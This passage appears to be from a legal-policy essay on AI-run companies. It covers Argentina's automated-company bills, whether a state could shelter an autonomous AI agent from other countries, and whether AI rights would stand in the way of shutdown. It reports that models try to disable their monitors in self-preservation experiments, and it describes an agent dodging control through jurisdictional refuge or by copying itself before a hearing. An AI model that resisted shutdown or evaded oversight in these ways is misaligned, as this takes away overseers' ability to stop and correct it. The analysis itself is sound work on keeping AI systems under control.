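The bill made little progress for several weeks, until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. The next day, Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen por el proyecto* (2026) covered a clash between Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, and Nissen, a critic of the bill, and described the automated company as one of the bill's most disputed parts. Specialists were still divided when the committee resumed its discussion later that month, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026).

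Bullrich announced in August that her party would change the bill to require automated companies to have responsible human beings. iProfesional says the aim is to ensure that outsiders can always identify a person behind an AI-run company. This would bring the bill closer to ordinary company law, but the effect depends on what "responsible" means. A person could be responsible for receiving lawsuits, for supervising the AI or for paying when the company cannot. Only the last protects a customer whose claim is larger than the company's assets, and few people would accept that liability without insurance.

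More than 30 organisations were not satisfied, including the Permanent Assembly for Human Rights, an association of environmental lawyers and an open AI laboratory called LAIA. In their letter to Bullrich and the Senate, they asked for article 14 and the whole DAO section to be removed, and for a public hearing before the committee issued its report. They wanted Congress to regulate AI-run companies in a separate law, with compulsory audits and insurance. They said they had been sending technical proposals since August and had received no formal reply to their request for a hearing.

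Their argument for a separate law is reasonable. A bill that replaces an entire company code contains hundreds of provisions unrelated to AI, and senators who want faster registration may have to accept automated companies to get it. But a separate law would take longer. Argentine businesses can already delegate decisions to AI, as iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* points out, and often do so without audits or a named supervisor. Deleting the articles would leave that practice unchanged.

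### The rival bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a bill in Argentina's lower house, would amend the existing companies law rather than replace it. It defines an automated company in nearly the same way as the government's bill and would give it full legal personality and limited liability, but would require every company structure to have at least one responsible human who lives in Argentina.

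In an automated company, this person would answer for the lawful operation of the system and for the company's duties to the tax office, workers and consumers. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, administrators and partners who had consented to or tolerated the vacancy would become personally liable for obligations that arose during it. For example, if the responsible person resigned on 1 March, nobody replaced her, and the company's AI caused a loss in June, the victims could claim against those partners' own savings.

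This is a better design than asking for a name, because it gives the owners a financial reason to keep the post filled, and the penalty stops growing once they fill it. But it relies on having administrators or partners to penalise. If the administrators were AI agents and the only partner was an empty company abroad, nobody with money would be liable. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring disclosure of every person who holds more than 10 per cent of a company or effectively controls it.

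The bill would also require larger or riskier automated companies to buy liability insurance, with the thresholds left to later regulations. All automated companies would have to keep records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. If a company voluntarily registered its critical AI systems, a court would presume that its responsible person had been diligent unless somebody proved otherwise. That presumption could be too generous, because registration is weak evidence that anyone supervises a system well.

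The bill requires DAOs to have a human contact in Argentina and to identify the people who ultimately own or control them. If a DAO operated anonymously, anyone who had governed its software in practice or profited from it would be liable without limit. Read literally, the rule could make a person who sold one token at a small profit liable for a $10 million loss. Courts would probably look for a narrower reading, and Congress could help by limiting the rule to people with substantial control or profits.

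The bill combines these duties with very fast registration. If a registry did not decide on a low-risk company within 24 working hours, the registration would take effect automatically, unless the company had failed to identify its real owners. Registries could audit no more than 5 per cent of companies in the simplified system each year, though the bill would allow them to audit the riskiest first.

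### Where the bill stands

The government's bill was still pending in early October 2026, and there was no sign of a Senate vote by the end of November. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026), a report on the Senate's long session late that month, does not cover the bill. Milei then called Congress into extraordinary session from 1 to 31 December. In such a session Congress may take up only the matters the president lists, as El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira, el gobierno convocó* (2026) explains. Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026) lists 11 matters, and the companies bill is not among them.

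Unless Milei adds the bill to the list, the Senate can't consider it until ordinary sessions resume in March 2027. The omission suggests that the bill was not a priority for the government at the end of the year, but it doesn't mean that the government has given up on it. The bill also faces opposition for reasons other than AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the upper house of Corrientes province expressed concern that several other articles would intrude on provincial powers.

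Automated companies do not yet exist in Argentine law, and any version of the proposal that passes will probably require more human involvement than the original did.

### A company for the example agent

The example agent manages a company registered in country A, and the agent's maker no longer exists. The table shows how well each form would suit the agent if A had adopted that form.

| Form | People the law requires | Fit for the example agent |
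|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | A founder, who then leaves | Closest to the facts, but probably dissolves after 90 days |
| Wyoming DAO | Somebody to file, a member (which can be a company) and a registered agent | Possible if the agent's smart contracts can be updated |
| Marshall Islands DAO | A local registered agent and identified large holders of votes | Difficult if the agent itself controls most of the votes |
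| Argentina's automated company, original bill | Shareholders and probably a legal representative | Good, if a passive shareholder and signatory remain |
| Argentina's DAO, original bill | A promoter, human administrators and identified members | Poor |
| Automated company in the Deputies' bill | A responsible person living in Argentina and identified owners | Poor once nobody fills these roles |

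Argentina's original bill would suit the agent best, because it would allow a company's board to consist of AI agents and would not require the shareholder to do anything. If the agent's maker were the shareholder and disappeared, its shares would pass to a liquidator or the state, which could then replace the board. A founder who wanted to prevent this would have to give the shares to somebody else or find a country that accepts companies without owners.

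Whoever runs a company, a registry can refuse to register it, demand missing information and, in many countries, dissolve it if it fails to file reports or has no registered agent. An AI agent might file the reports and pay the fees on time, but it would find it harder to replace a registered agent that resigned, because registered agents usually have to know who their clients are. A government could therefore make it difficult to keep a company going with no human behind it by requiring registered agents to confirm every year that they have spoken to a human controller.

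Dissolving the company would do little by itself to stop the agent. The company's bank would probably close its account, and careful suppliers would stop dealing with it. But the registry in A cannot turn off servers in B or move coins without the key. The agent might go on trading without a company, as it could have done from the start.

A hasty dissolution could hurt the customers in C, who have no other legal person to sue. A dissolved American LLC generally continues to exist long enough to settle its debts, so claimants can still sue it. But in England, a company ceases to exist when the registrar strikes it off, and its creditors have to ask a court to restore it before they can sue.

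The registry or the customers would do better to ask a court in A to appoint a liquidator, who would take over management of the company from the agent and could collect the company's assets and examine its records. If the company had rented the servers in its own name, the liquidator would also become the hosts' customer and could tell them to preserve the agent's data or shut the agent down. That would put someone in control of the agent again, provided the hosts and courts in B accepted the liquidator's authority.

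## Whether one country can shelter an AI from the others

A liquidator appointed in country A has no power in country B unless B's law recognizes the appointment. A government that wants to stop an AI system in another country faces the same limit. The system may then have a jurisdictional refuge, which is protection from one country's law or territory against action by other countries.

### Registration, location and protection

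A country can shelter an AI system in three ways. It can give the system legal status on paper, usually by registering a company that the system runs. It can host the system on servers that foreign police cannot reach. It can also pass a law that bars people from shutting the system down or handing it over to another country. Many countries register companies that an AI could run, and every country with data centres offers a place to host one, usually without meaning to.

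No country is known to offer an AI system legal protection against shutdown. Even President Milei, whose government proposed Argentina's automated companies, does not promise it. Harari warned that a country giving AI agents legal status might become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations could govern the inhabitants. Milei replied that legal status would let the authorities fine these entities, disable them, seize their assets or dissolve them, as Daily Maverick reported. He is offering to register automated companies, though his promises of low company taxes and no AI regulation might also attract servers.

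The existing laws that come closest to sheltering an AI are those that protect data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A Chinese host could therefore break the law by sending an agent's weights to a foreign prosecutor. But the Chinese authorities could shut the agent down themselves, so it would be safe only as long as they wanted it to be.

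A government could shelter the agent better by owning it, because courts usually cannot seize a foreign state's property unless that state uses it for business. But the agent would then have an owner that other governments could hold responsible for it.

### Why a state's power to act stops at its border

International lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make laws, its power to judge cases, and its power to act physically (enforcement jurisdiction). Country C could regulate AI services sold to its residents, wherever the servers are. Its courts could hear the customers' claims and order the agent's company to pay. But C's police could not enter B to unplug a server.

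The leading case arose from a collision on the high seas on 2 August 1926, when a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish one, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities prosecuted one of its officers, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law authorised it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that Turkey could prosecute unless a rule forbade it, and found no such rule.

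According to the judgment (published by WorldCourts), a state may not exercise its power "in any form" in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. But at home, a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to people, property and events abroad. Turkey could try Demons because he was in Turkey. Later treaties usually leave prosecution over collisions to the ship's flag state or the officer's own country, but they did not change the limit on acting abroad.

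States disagree about whether an officer breaks this rule by logging in to a foreign server from the officer's own country. In 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with promises of jobs, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court accepted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents. A remote shutdown would be harder to defend than copying files, because it stops something from working on another state's territory.

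### Extradition, asylum and legal assistance

Governments return fugitives to each other under extradition treaties, which cover people wanted for trial or punishment for a crime. These treaties do not fit an AI agent, partly because no court can try one and partly because an agent can be copied. A country could hand over a complete copy of the agent while the original kept running on its own territory. To achieve what a surrender normally does, the country handing over the agent would have to delete every copy on its territory, and the requesting country would then need its own copy only as evidence.

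Asylum in one country would not protect an AI system's copies in other countries. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects a person who is outside their own country and has a well-founded fear of persecution there, for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. A state could pass a separate law giving AI systems something like asylum. But refusing to send a refugee back protects them because they can only be in one place. An AI system with copies in five countries could have asylum in one of them while the authorities in the other four deleted the copies there.

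Mutual legal assistance treaties suit software better because they deal with evidence and property. If C's prosecutors suspected a crime, they could ask B to search the hosts' premises, copy the server logs and the agent's stored state, and freeze money connected with the crime. These requests often take months, but an agent can move or erase its data in minutes. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which more than 70 countries have joined, lets one member ask another to preserve computer data at once, before sending the full request.

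These treaties are mainly for obtaining evidence, so C could not rely on them to make B delete an agent. B can usually refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. The treaties also help little if nobody has committed a crime, and the service failure in the example may not have involved one. The customers could instead win a civil judgment in C and ask a court in B to enforce it, but a judgment against the company in A would reach only that company's assets.

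### Recognising a legal person from another country

A country recognizes a legal person created under another country's law when it accepts that the person exists and can sue, own property and make contracts. American courts base recognition on comity, their voluntary respect for other states' laws. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a man in Alabama refused to pay bills of exchange that a Georgia bank had bought there, arguing that a company from another state could not make contracts in Alabama. The Supreme Court ruled that such a company could, unless Alabama had forbidden it.

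*How to Count AIs* (2026) cites this case to support a plan to register companies run by AI, which it calls A-corps. Countries could recognise each other's A-corps, as they do ordinary companies, provided the A-corps met minimum standards. Each A-corp would be publicly linked to known people, so the plan would not help an agent that has no link to anyone.

Members of the European Union must accept each other's companies, which goes further than comity. In 1992 a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in England, where it never traded. They wanted to do business in Denmark without meeting the Danish minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register a branch. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that the refusal broke EU law, because choosing the member state with the least restrictive company rules is not in itself an abuse, though Denmark could still act against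 fraud.

Under the *Centros* ruling, if one EU country allowed companies run entirely by AI, the others would probably have to accept them, although they could impose proportionate rules to protect the public. A single permissive legislature could therefore have a wider effect in the EU than anywhere else. The ruling does not cover a company from Argentina.

Courts have also recognised foreign legal persons of a kind that does not exist in their own law. In 1976 a labourer found a bronze statue of the god Shiva near a ruined temple in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. A Canadian company later bought it, and police seized it in London. In *Bumper Development Corporation Ltd v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991), the English Court of Appeal let the temple claim the statue because Indian law treated the temple as a legal person, even though a temple in England could not have sued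 in the same way. Lord Justice Purchas acknowledged the difficulty of accepting a claimant that was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones".

*From Slaves to Synths* (2026) says there is little question that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and that other states would probably recognise it. *Bumper* only partly supports that prediction, because the temple sought to recover a single statue, acted through human representatives and posed no danger to anyone in England. A judge might be more cautious about letting an AI open a bank account and trade with the public.

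Burri (2016), a professor of international law at the University of St Gallen, doubts that countries would accept even an ordinary company form if somebody used it to house an autonomous system. He argues that countries recognise each other's companies because they know the forms and what people use them for, and that such a company would probably face legal challenges at home and abroad. This seems right if the company's public records show that an AI controls it, but if they show nothing unusual, nobody would know there was anything to challenge.

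Recognition also gives an AI less shelter than its supporters or critics may expect. A recognised company has to obey local law, and others can sue it and seize its assets.

### Grounds for refusal and Harari's question

A state can refuse recognition by statute, as Utah has done for AI. Without a statute, a court can usually refuse to apply a foreign rule that conflicts with its own country's basic public policy. A court might reasonably hesitate to accept a foreign legal form that leaves local victims with the losses. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their business among many of them, each with very little capital. The paper is about liability rather than recognition.

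A complete refusal could hurt those victims. Świerczyński and Więckowski point out in *A Uniform Artificial Intelligence Statute* that the liability rules depend on whether the law treats an AI as a thing or as a legal person. If C treated a foreign AI person as only a thing, the AI's customers could lose the only defendant they could sue.

C could avoid this by letting people sue the AI without letting the AI sue anyone. Many American states already have such a rule for companies from elsewhere that do business there without registering. These companies cannot sue in the state's courts until they register, though they can still be sued.

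At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari asked what would happen if other countries recognized AIs as legal persons, according to The Christian Post. He imagined the United States giving legal personhood to millions of AIs, which would then run millions of new companies. Other countries would have to decide whether to accept them.

The law fairly clearly allows most countries to refuse the AIs, but that would not exclude companies run by them. If an AI in Harari's example ran an ordinary American corporation, other countries would already recognise the corporation, even if they refused the AI. To exclude it, they would have to change their rules on foreign companies, for example by requiring each one to name a human controller. A country that depends on American trade might find that expensive.

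Harari also asked whether a country would extend religious freedom to a sect founded by AIs. A country can accept a foreign legal person for business without doing so. In the dispute over the Sabarimala temple, India's Supreme Court did not accept that a Hindu deity has constitutional rights, even though the deity is a juristic person.

An AI agent in country B can sell its services to customers in country C without any copy of it entering C, so border controls on software would miss it. C has more control over the banks, internet providers and customers the agent deals with there. According to ForkLog, Harari compared AI systems to immigrants who move between countries at the speed of light and need no visas, but this exaggerates how much an AI has to move.

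### HavenCo's refuge on Sealand

Entrepreneurs have tried before to put computers beyond the reach of every government. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes HavenCo, a company that in 2000 installed servers on a wartime gun platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo's founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, had considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla but rejected it because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could order a company to close.

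HavenCo offered to host almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and laundering drug money. It planned to have armed guards and machine rooms full of nitrogen, which nobody could enter without breathing equipment. Eventually it hoped to keep customers' data encrypted even while its computers processed it, so that its own staff could not see what customers were doing. The sealed hardware that AI agents use is meant to provide the same protection. The founders thought revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

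HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. It installed few servers and never filled the rooms with nitrogen. After the firm that ran its cable connection went bankrupt, HavenCo used a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that hosting on land cost a tenth as much.

Grimmelmann explains that few people needed what HavenCo sold. If a company stored its emails on Sealand, a court at home could still order its managers to hand them over and jail any who refused. To escape the order, the whole company would have had to leave the country. Criminals could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card, and many other customers could find a country where their material was legal. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's one publicly confirmed client, later used a host in Arkansas.

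An ownerless agent would have no managers at home for a court to jail, so a foreign location might shelter it better than Sealand sheltered HavenCo's customers. The agent would still have to get paid, and Lackey concluded that sovereignty is of little use without banks and other commercial support. Cryptocurrency makes this less of an obstacle than it was in 2002, though the agent's customers may still prefer to pay by card.

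HavenCo's most damaging dispute was with Sealand, its own protector. In 2002 an entrepreneur asked to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would push Britain to act against them. Lackey decided to leave, and HavenCo agreed to repay its debts to him. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days and took control of the servers, in effect nationalising the company. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes this.

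Lackey had no independent court on Sealand to decide who was right. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, with no working institutions behind the law it relied on. He writes in *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) that HavenCo "took law itself a bit too much for granted".

Sealand's own position was just as weak. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann describes Sealand's claim that other governments had recognised it by stamping its passports and by sending a diplomat there during a hostage crisis in 1978. Those governments generally said they had not meant to recognise it. Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them. When Sealand caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and a firefighting tug came to help.

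A very small state that sheltered an agent could demand a larger share of the agent's income each year and threaten to cut the power if it did not pay. Sealed keys would not prevent this. A larger country with independent courts would be a safer host, but it would risk losing more trade and more treaties by sheltering the agent.

### Ships' flags of convenience

Flags of convenience have lasted much longer than HavenCo. A shipowner can register a ship in a country that neither the owner nor the crew has any connection to, and that country's law then applies on board at sea. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register about two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage.

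These registers lasted partly because other states accepted their flags. Treaties of 1958 and 1982 require a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but do not define one. A 1986 convention that would have made the requirement stricter never came into force. Unlike HavenCo, the registers also had supporters in large trading countries, because the system lowered shipowners' taxes and wage bills and importers' freight costs.

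Countries with busy ports responded by setting conditions for entry and left the registers alone. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, a group of European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships in their ports under common rules. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship and, after repeated detentions, ban it from the group's ports. The group also publishes a blacklist of flags with poor records and inspects their ships more often. A separate treaty on oil pollution requires large tankers to carry insurance, and its members must enforce this against visiting ships under any flag.

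A register for companies run by AI would probably last if it helped businesses in large countries, because those countries would then have a reason to tolerate it. C could copy the port states by admitting foreign AI companies only if they had insurance and a human the authorities could reach. It could order its banks and cloud companies to refuse the rest. This would work well against a company that needs a bank account in C, but less well against an agent that takes cryptocurrency and delivers its work over the internet, because the agent doesn't have to pass through a port to deliver, as a cargo ship does.

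### What a sheltering state owes other states

A state that shelters a dangerous AI system may break international law even if it did not build or direct the system. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 without finding that it had laid the mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

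B might not know that one of its data centres is running a harmful agent until C tells it. C should therefore send B a formal notice with evidence, perhaps through one of the channels that governments are setting up for AI incidents, so that B can't later claim it didn't know. C would also have to show that the agent was violating C's own rights as a state. An attack on C's power stations would probably qualify, but a failed commercial service that cost private customers $10 million probably would not.

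States also disagree about whether this duty binds them in relation to computer networks. A 2015 report by a United Nations group of government experts included a similar rule, but only as a voluntary norm.

If the duty applies, B is responsible for its own failure to act. It would also be responsible for the agent's conduct if it directed the agent or adopted that conduct as its own, as Iran's leaders did when they endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A law against shutting the agent down might not amount to either, but it would make B's failure to act easy to prove.

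C would have three main ways to respond, and the more forceful the response, the stricter the legal conditions. The conditions for countermeasures and necessity come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

| Response | When C may use it | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful act | At any time | Ending voluntary aid to B | It works only if B needs something from C |
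| Countermeasure | After B has broken a duty it owes to C | Suspending a trade concession that a treaty promises to B | It must be proportionate, involve no force and be reversible where possible |
| Plea of necessity | When a grave and imminent danger threatens an essential interest and C has no other way to stop it | Disabling servers in B remotely | It must not seriously harm B's essential interests, and C may owe compensation |

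C could also try to justify a remote shutdown as a countermeasure if B had refused to act. Countermeasures must be reversible where possible, so suspending the agent would be easier to justify than deleting it, because B could restart it once the governments had settled their dispute. C would normally have to warn B and offer to negotiate first, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights.

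Necessity does not require B to have done anything wrong. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, another tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground outside British territorial waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later used the bombing as an example of necessity. But courts have been strict about the plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers had justified abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube, because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent.

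The *Corfu Channel* judgment also gives states a reason not to act alone. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the deaths.

### Countries A, B and C

In the example, A provides a registration and B a location, but no country protects the agent. C would probably recognise the company in A. This would help the customers, who could then sue the company in C and ask a court in A to enforce the judgment. If A had made the agent itself a legal person, C could let the customers sue the agent without allowing it to hold a bank account or trade in C.

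B has no obvious reason to shelter the agent, so C should begin by asking B for help. C's regulator could ask B's authorities to have the hosts suspend the agent and preserve its data. It should also ask for a court in B to secure the agent's coins first, since a shutdown could destroy the only key to them.

If B refused, the loss of $10 million would probably not justify countermeasures, let alone a plea of necessity. C could still forbid its banks to process payments to the agent and make its internet providers block the service. These steps would protect new customers but not compensate existing ones.

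C's legal position would be much stronger if the same agent began breaking into hospital computers in C. C could notify B, demand that B suspend the agent, and take countermeasures if B did nothing. If patients' lives were in immediate danger and B would not act in time, C might be able to justify disabling the servers remotely.

If B passed a law protecting the agent from shutdown, B's police and courts could not help C, but B would still have its duties to C, because a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking international law. The agent would be most secure if B were a large country that C would not risk offending. Even then, B's law would protect only the copies in B. If the agent had also rented servers in a fourth country, C could ask the government there to shut them down.

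## Whether legal rights would stand in the way of shutdown

A country could protect an AI system from shutdown without intending to shelter it from anyone. If its parliament gave some AI systems rights, those might include a right to continue existing, and the country's own police would then need a legal reason to switch such a system off. Several prominent people in AI oppose rights for AI largely for this reason. A legal scholar and a philosopher replied in October 2026 that AI systems can have both rights and an off switch.

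### The argument from shutdown

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, warned in a Guardian interview in December 2025 that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", as quoted in The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*. He compared giving AI systems rights to giving citizenship to hostile aliens. LiFO's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη δείχνει σημάδια αυτοσυντήρησης, προειδοποιεί επιστήμονας* reports that he was worried because models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, such as trying to disable the systems that monitor them.

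Bengio's remark compresses an argument with four steps:

1. An AI with rights would have a claim to continued existence.
2. That claim would limit what other people, including the state, may do to the AI.
3. Safety may require people to stop a dangerous system at once and on suspicion.
4. Rights would therefore make dangerous systems harder to stop.

Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark discussed robot rights on a panel at Davos in January 2026. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) credits both men, in its reference list, with the line that granting such rights and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history". The order matters because a government might grant rights to fairly harmless systems and still be bound by them when much more capable ones arrive.

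Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is more worried about what models will do. Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos* reports that he told the BBC that models would be harder to control if people taught them to think they have feelings and rights. A model could act on that belief in a country where it has no rights, so a law against AI personhood would not remove the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports that Suleyman sees no evidence that current systems are conscious. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want everyone to stop developing AI until they could prevent that by design.

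### Which kinds of status include a right to exist

Only some kinds of legal status would give an AI the right to demand to go on existing. A company has no such right. Alexander and Simon point out that states create companies and can dissolve them, so an AI with only the legal personhood of a company raises no new problem about shutdown.

States do not have complete discretion to dissolve a company. American statutes list the grounds, such as fraud or a failure to file reports, and the company can contest the decision in court. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a college's charter, and states then began to reserve the power to change charters. But a company that breaks the filing rules cannot defend itself by arguing that it deserves to exist. Dissolving the company would not stop the AI itself, though a liquidator could switch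 off an AI that the company owned.

Natural-type personhood, by contrast, protects its holder for the holder's own sake and needs a stronger justification than commercial convenience. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that some possible AI systems would not differ from human beings in any morally relevant way, and that people would owe them similar consideration. They also argue that creating such a system would add to people's duties towards it.

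Alexander and Simon suggest six criteria for natural-type personhood: reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, consciousness or the capacity to feel, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They leave open which of these are necessary, and they judge that current language models do not qualify. Under the moral criteria, a system that nobody can make safe would probably never acquire the right to exist. But a system might meet the criteria and become dangerous later, perhaps after years of changes to its memory. On Alexander and Simon's view, it would keep its personhood, just as human beings do when they turn to crime.

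*Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* explains a proposal by Nadia Batenka, a law professor at Florida State University, that the more autonomous or aware an AI is, the fewer legal rights it should have. This would reverse the usual relationship between abilities and rights. Her main concern is that developers could otherwise use highly autonomous systems to shield themselves from liability. Her rule would also withhold rights from the systems that are hardest to control, which directly addresses Bengio's worry. However, it would give the least protection to the AIs with the strongest moral claim to it.

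### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

Alexander and Simon assume, for the sake of argument, that some future AI is a natural person with a right to what they call continuity of existence. The right would protect it from permanent deletion and let it keep a single identity and a stored state. They argue that suspension does not violate this right, because the system can later resume where it stopped.

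On their account, suspension restricts only the system's liberty. The law already restricts human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pretrial detention and compulsory psychiatric care. Unlike a human prisoner, a suspended AI does not age or experience the detention, although it could lose customers and its skills could be out of date when it restarts.

People would keep their own rights to life and security, which treaties oblige states to protect. When rights conflict, many courts ask whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Suspension would normally pass this test, because it removes most of the danger and harms the AI much less than deletion would.

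Alexander and Simon imagine that a trusted AI, not itself a legal person, would watch AI persons for signs of danger and quickly suspend any that showed them, possibly before any hearing. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the suspended system. Since the system usually could not attend, a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it. The board might also order retraining, as courts sometimes order psychiatric treatment. If the system had already done serious harm, it would get a trial with a higher standard of proof, and a sentence of deletion would count as a death penalty.

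They expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part of this scheme. American law has some precedents, such as no-fly lists and the continued confinement of sex offenders whom a court considers likely to reoffend.

They cite Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company as evidence that preservation is affordable. The promise is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only one set of weights per model, while a scheme for AI persons would also have to save the memory and current state of every individual system.

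The answer to Bengio also depends on how broad the right is. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for AI systems to have a right against "any non-consensual external interference", which would rule out suspension as well as deletion. Bengio is correct about a right that broad. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends AI rights, accepts in *Debatable AI Persons* that partial legal protections would "hobble" safety measures such as shutdown, testing and confinement. Alexander and Simon claim that an off switch would be at least as feasible with rights as without them, partly because rights might make an AI more willing to accept suspension. Salib and Goldstein defend a related view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

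### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In 1972 the American government stopped paying disability benefits to a Virginia man named George Eldridge after reviewing his medical records. He argued that officials owed him a hearing before they stopped the money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because he would receive the missed payments if he won. American courts still use the case to decide what procedure the government owes someone before it takes away liberty or property. They weigh three factors:

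- the interest that the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Alexander and Simon mention the test but do not work through a case. To apply it to the example agent, suppose that country B, where the agent's servers are, follows the American rule and has recognised the agent as a natural person.

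| Factor | Suspension | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent stands to lose | Time, income and customers | Its existence |
| Risk of a mistake | Officials can restart the agent | Nobody can correct the mistake |
| B's interest | Preventing another loss before the agent can copy itself elsewhere | Saving storage costs and removing the risk that somebody restarts it |
| Likely result | Suspend at once and hold a prompt hearing | Hold a full hearing first and require strong evidence |

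Suspicion may be enough to justify suspending an agent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a week's suspension would cost the agent $5,000 in income, and another failure that week would cost its customers $10 million. If *p* is the probability of another failure, suspension is worthwhile in money terms when *p* × 10,000,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5,000. This is true for any *p* above about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

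The same calculation would justify suspending almost any agent that handles large sums, including thousands that are harmless, so the hearing has to come quickly. B could also compensate agents it suspends by mistake, which would give officials a reason to be selective.

The Supreme Court has been more willing to allow seizure without a prior hearing when the property could be moved before the hearing. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), it allowed officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing because somebody could have sailed it away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), it applied the *Mathews* factors to a house in Hawaii and required notice and a hearing before the seizure, since a house can't be moved. An agent that can copy itself in minutes is more like the yacht, because it could copy itself elsewhere before a hearing took place.

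Deletion would probably fail the test on these facts, because the service failure cost money but injured nobody, and suspension would already have stopped the agent from causing another. American courts require clear and convincing evidence before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital, and they would presumably require at least as much before a state destroyed a legal person.

Cutting the power to the agent's sealed hardware, however, might destroy its keys and memory and turn an intended suspension into a partial deletion. B's officials should disconnect the machine from the network and try to save its state before cutting the power. Some sealed hardware can store an encrypted copy that only the same program on the same machine can open. In that case, B would have to keep the machine as well as the data.

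### Hoel and Aguirre's rights monster

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any rights for AI would lead towards human disempowerment. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Their title recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more pleasure from everything than people do that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

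Hoel and Aguirre hold that natural-type personhood requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious at all. They also argue that any consciousness these systems do have is the wrong kind for personhood, and that the increasingly swarm-like design of advanced systems makes this problem worse.

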